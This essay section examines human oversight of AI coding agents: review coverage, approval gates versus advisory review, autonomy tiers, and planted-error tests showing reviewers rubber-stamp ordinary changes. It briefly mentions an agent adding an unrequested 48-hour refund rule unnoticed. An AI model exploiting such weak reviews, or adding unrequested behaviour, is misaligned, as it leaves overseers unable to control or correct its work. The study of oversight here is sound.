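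Teams that set targets for review coverage have to specify who does the reviewing. Osmani reports that Anthropic's review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%, but software did the additional reviews. Review depth is harder to measure, since a quota for comments would probably produce more comments saying "looks good to me". The share of planted faults that reviewers catch would be harder to inflate.

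### Keeping an understanding of the system

Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Tower Keeps Rising* that developers used to understand their shared system partly because changing it was inconvenient. To alter a colleague's storage code, Ronacher usually had to read it and ask questions, and sometimes he and his colleagues had to work out again why the system behaved as it did. An agent can make the change without any such conversation, so developers can still talk to one another, he writes, but nothing forces them to.

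In *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026) suggest using explicit boundaries, automated checks and focused human review to protect people's judgement where speed creates risk.

Teams can also restore some of the lost conversation by discussing a plan before the agent starts. *socialize the plan* (2026), an account of one team's practice, recommends getting colleagues' feedback on the plan and on how to verify the result. The person running the agent remains responsible for making sure the code works. Colleagues still learn from each other and can object before any code exists, but they hear only what the code is meant to do, which may differ from what it does. If nobody had asked about a time limit when discussing the refund feature, the agent could still have added its 48-hour rule without anyone knowing.

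The person who merges a change needs to be able to explain the code. Osmani wants each pull request to state the purpose of the change and the alternatives the agent ruled out, which the agent can record as it works. This saves the reviewer from guessing, but the author could submit the agent's explanation without reading it. A colleague can test the author's understanding by asking, for example, what happens if a customer cancels while a payment is pending. At five minutes per change, questions about 40 changes a week would take nearly seven hours of staff time, counting both people, so a team may want to reserve them for changes that could do real damage.

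When Willison and Alex Garcia fixed security faults in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, they made sure that two people looked at each problem. For most faults, one created tests that exposed the problem and the other implemented the fix. They spent almost a week on the fixes and their review. Willison found the arrangement very productive, but few teams could find the time to do this for every change.

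Thomas Berdy, a new engineer at Duthu's company, found an easier way to check his understanding of the codebase. He built a daily quiz with questions based on its tests, and scored three out of ten. His scores over time could show whether he is catching up, although the quiz can only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Many practitioners also want each change to have a named owner. Under Osmani's rule, the owner is whoever merges it. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' study claims that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because people then know that they own the result. Ownership also limits the pace of work. Ronacher writes that he will remain the bottleneck while he is accountable. If a firm names an owner for every change but doesn't limit how many changes each person owns, it will know whom to blame, but nobody will understand the changes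 any better.

Regular work without agents might help people keep their skills. Osmani sometimes stops running agents altogether and concentrates on one hard problem. He does this to think clearly, but a team could set aside similar time for practice. One afternoon a week would take about a tenth of everyone's working time.

There is little evidence that practising for an afternoon a week would be enough to maintain an engineer's skills. The Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study worked without AI on some days, and their results still dropped, though the cause is uncertain. The trials with beginners compared ways of doing a new task, so they don't show whether regular practice would preserve an experienced engineer's skills.

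### The authority to refuse

An engineer who understands a change still needs to be able to stop it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can still carry out an action that a person has rejected, from an effective gate, where the person's decision determines what the system can do next. For example, an engineer's review of a release is only advisory if the release tool doesn't check her decision.

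A working approval gate is of little use if a reviewer is penalized for using it to stop a change. With a real right to refuse, she could pause an agent, send a change back or take longer to review it, and her manager would have to adjust the delivery date. The firm would also have to look for indirect penalties, such as output counts that give no credit for rejecting a bad change.

A right to refuse changes would delay some good ones, and a few people might use it to avoid work. A firm could reduce both problems by asking for a one-line reason and letting a second engineer overrule the refusal. That engineer would then own the change.

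Osmani, Duthu and Ronacher mostly describe slowing down as a choice about their own work, and none of them reports what happens when a manager disagrees, so their accounts are not evidence for a protected right to refuse. The case for that right rests on the argument that people can't control an agent they have no authority to stop. Osmani does warn managers that cutting the people who review code, on the grounds that AI has made the team faster, will lead to incidents later.

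Teams can record each refusal and what happened after it to see whether people use their right to refuse an agent's changes. If nobody refuses a change for six months, that could mean every change was good, people missed the bad ones, or they were afraid to object.

### Testing whether approval is real

In their working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose classifying agents by how people supervise them in practice, using five tiers of autonomy from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. Their example is a lending agent that fills in a loan application but pauses before each change to the bank's systems. At T3, an agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

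An agent belongs at T2 only if the log shows that people take time over their approvals, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If they consistently accept by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, even if its settings require approval. The agent has then become more autonomous than the bank's policy specifies, although nobody changed its permissions.

Teams can easily record how long reviewers take and what share of proposals they edit or reject, but these measures are easy to misread. A reviewer may take a long time because they left the request open over lunch, or make few corrections because the agent is good. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a more direct test, in which the system occasionally presents a harmless action that is clearly wrong and intercepts it if somebody approves it. The share of these actions that people catch is an estimate of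 how well they check. Hsu and colleagues say only that these measures "may be important to consider".

Anthropic's planted-command test showed that planting errors can expose approvals that provide little protection, but it did not measure whether people decide better once they see their own results. Planting errors takes staff time. It also makes errors more common than usual, which may make people more alert and the results look better than they should. Staff should know that the firm does this. If individual scores affected appraisals, people might warn each other or reject good work to be safe, so it would be better to report results for the whole team and to count wrongly rejected changes.

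The figures in this table are invented. They describe one month for a team of five engineers whose policy is that a person reviews every agent-written change.

| | Ordinary changes | High-risk changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 160 | 40 |
| Median length | 120 lines | 90 lines |
| Median time spent on review | 50 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Edited or rejected | 6 (4%) | 12 (30%) |
| Planted errors caught | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

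The engineers can't have read most of the ordinary changes, because a person reading 300 lines an hour needs 24 minutes to read 120 lines. A report to the team's managers could still truthfully say that people had reviewed all 200 changes. On high-risk changes, the engineers spent slightly more than the 18 minutes they would need to read a typical one. They edited or rejected few ordinary changes, which could mean that the agents do this work well, but the engineers also missed eight of the ten planted errors. By Hsu and colleagues' standard, the agents are at T2 for high-risk changes and at T3 for ordinary ones.

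Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the engineers' catch rate. If they catch two, their true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. If they catch 12 out of 60 over six months, the range narrows to about 11% to 32%.

Reading all the ordinary changes at that speed would take 64 hours a month, or almost 13 hours for each engineer. The team now spends a little over two hours on them in total. It could find the extra time or have the agents make fewer changes. It could also stop requiring human approval for ordinary changes and rely on automated review, staged releases and a tested way to undo mistakes.

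Dropping the requirement would remove less protection than it seems, because the engineers were catching few errors in those changes. It would also make the policy match what the team does. Hsu and colleagues write that an agent that works without approval but fails safely may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person.
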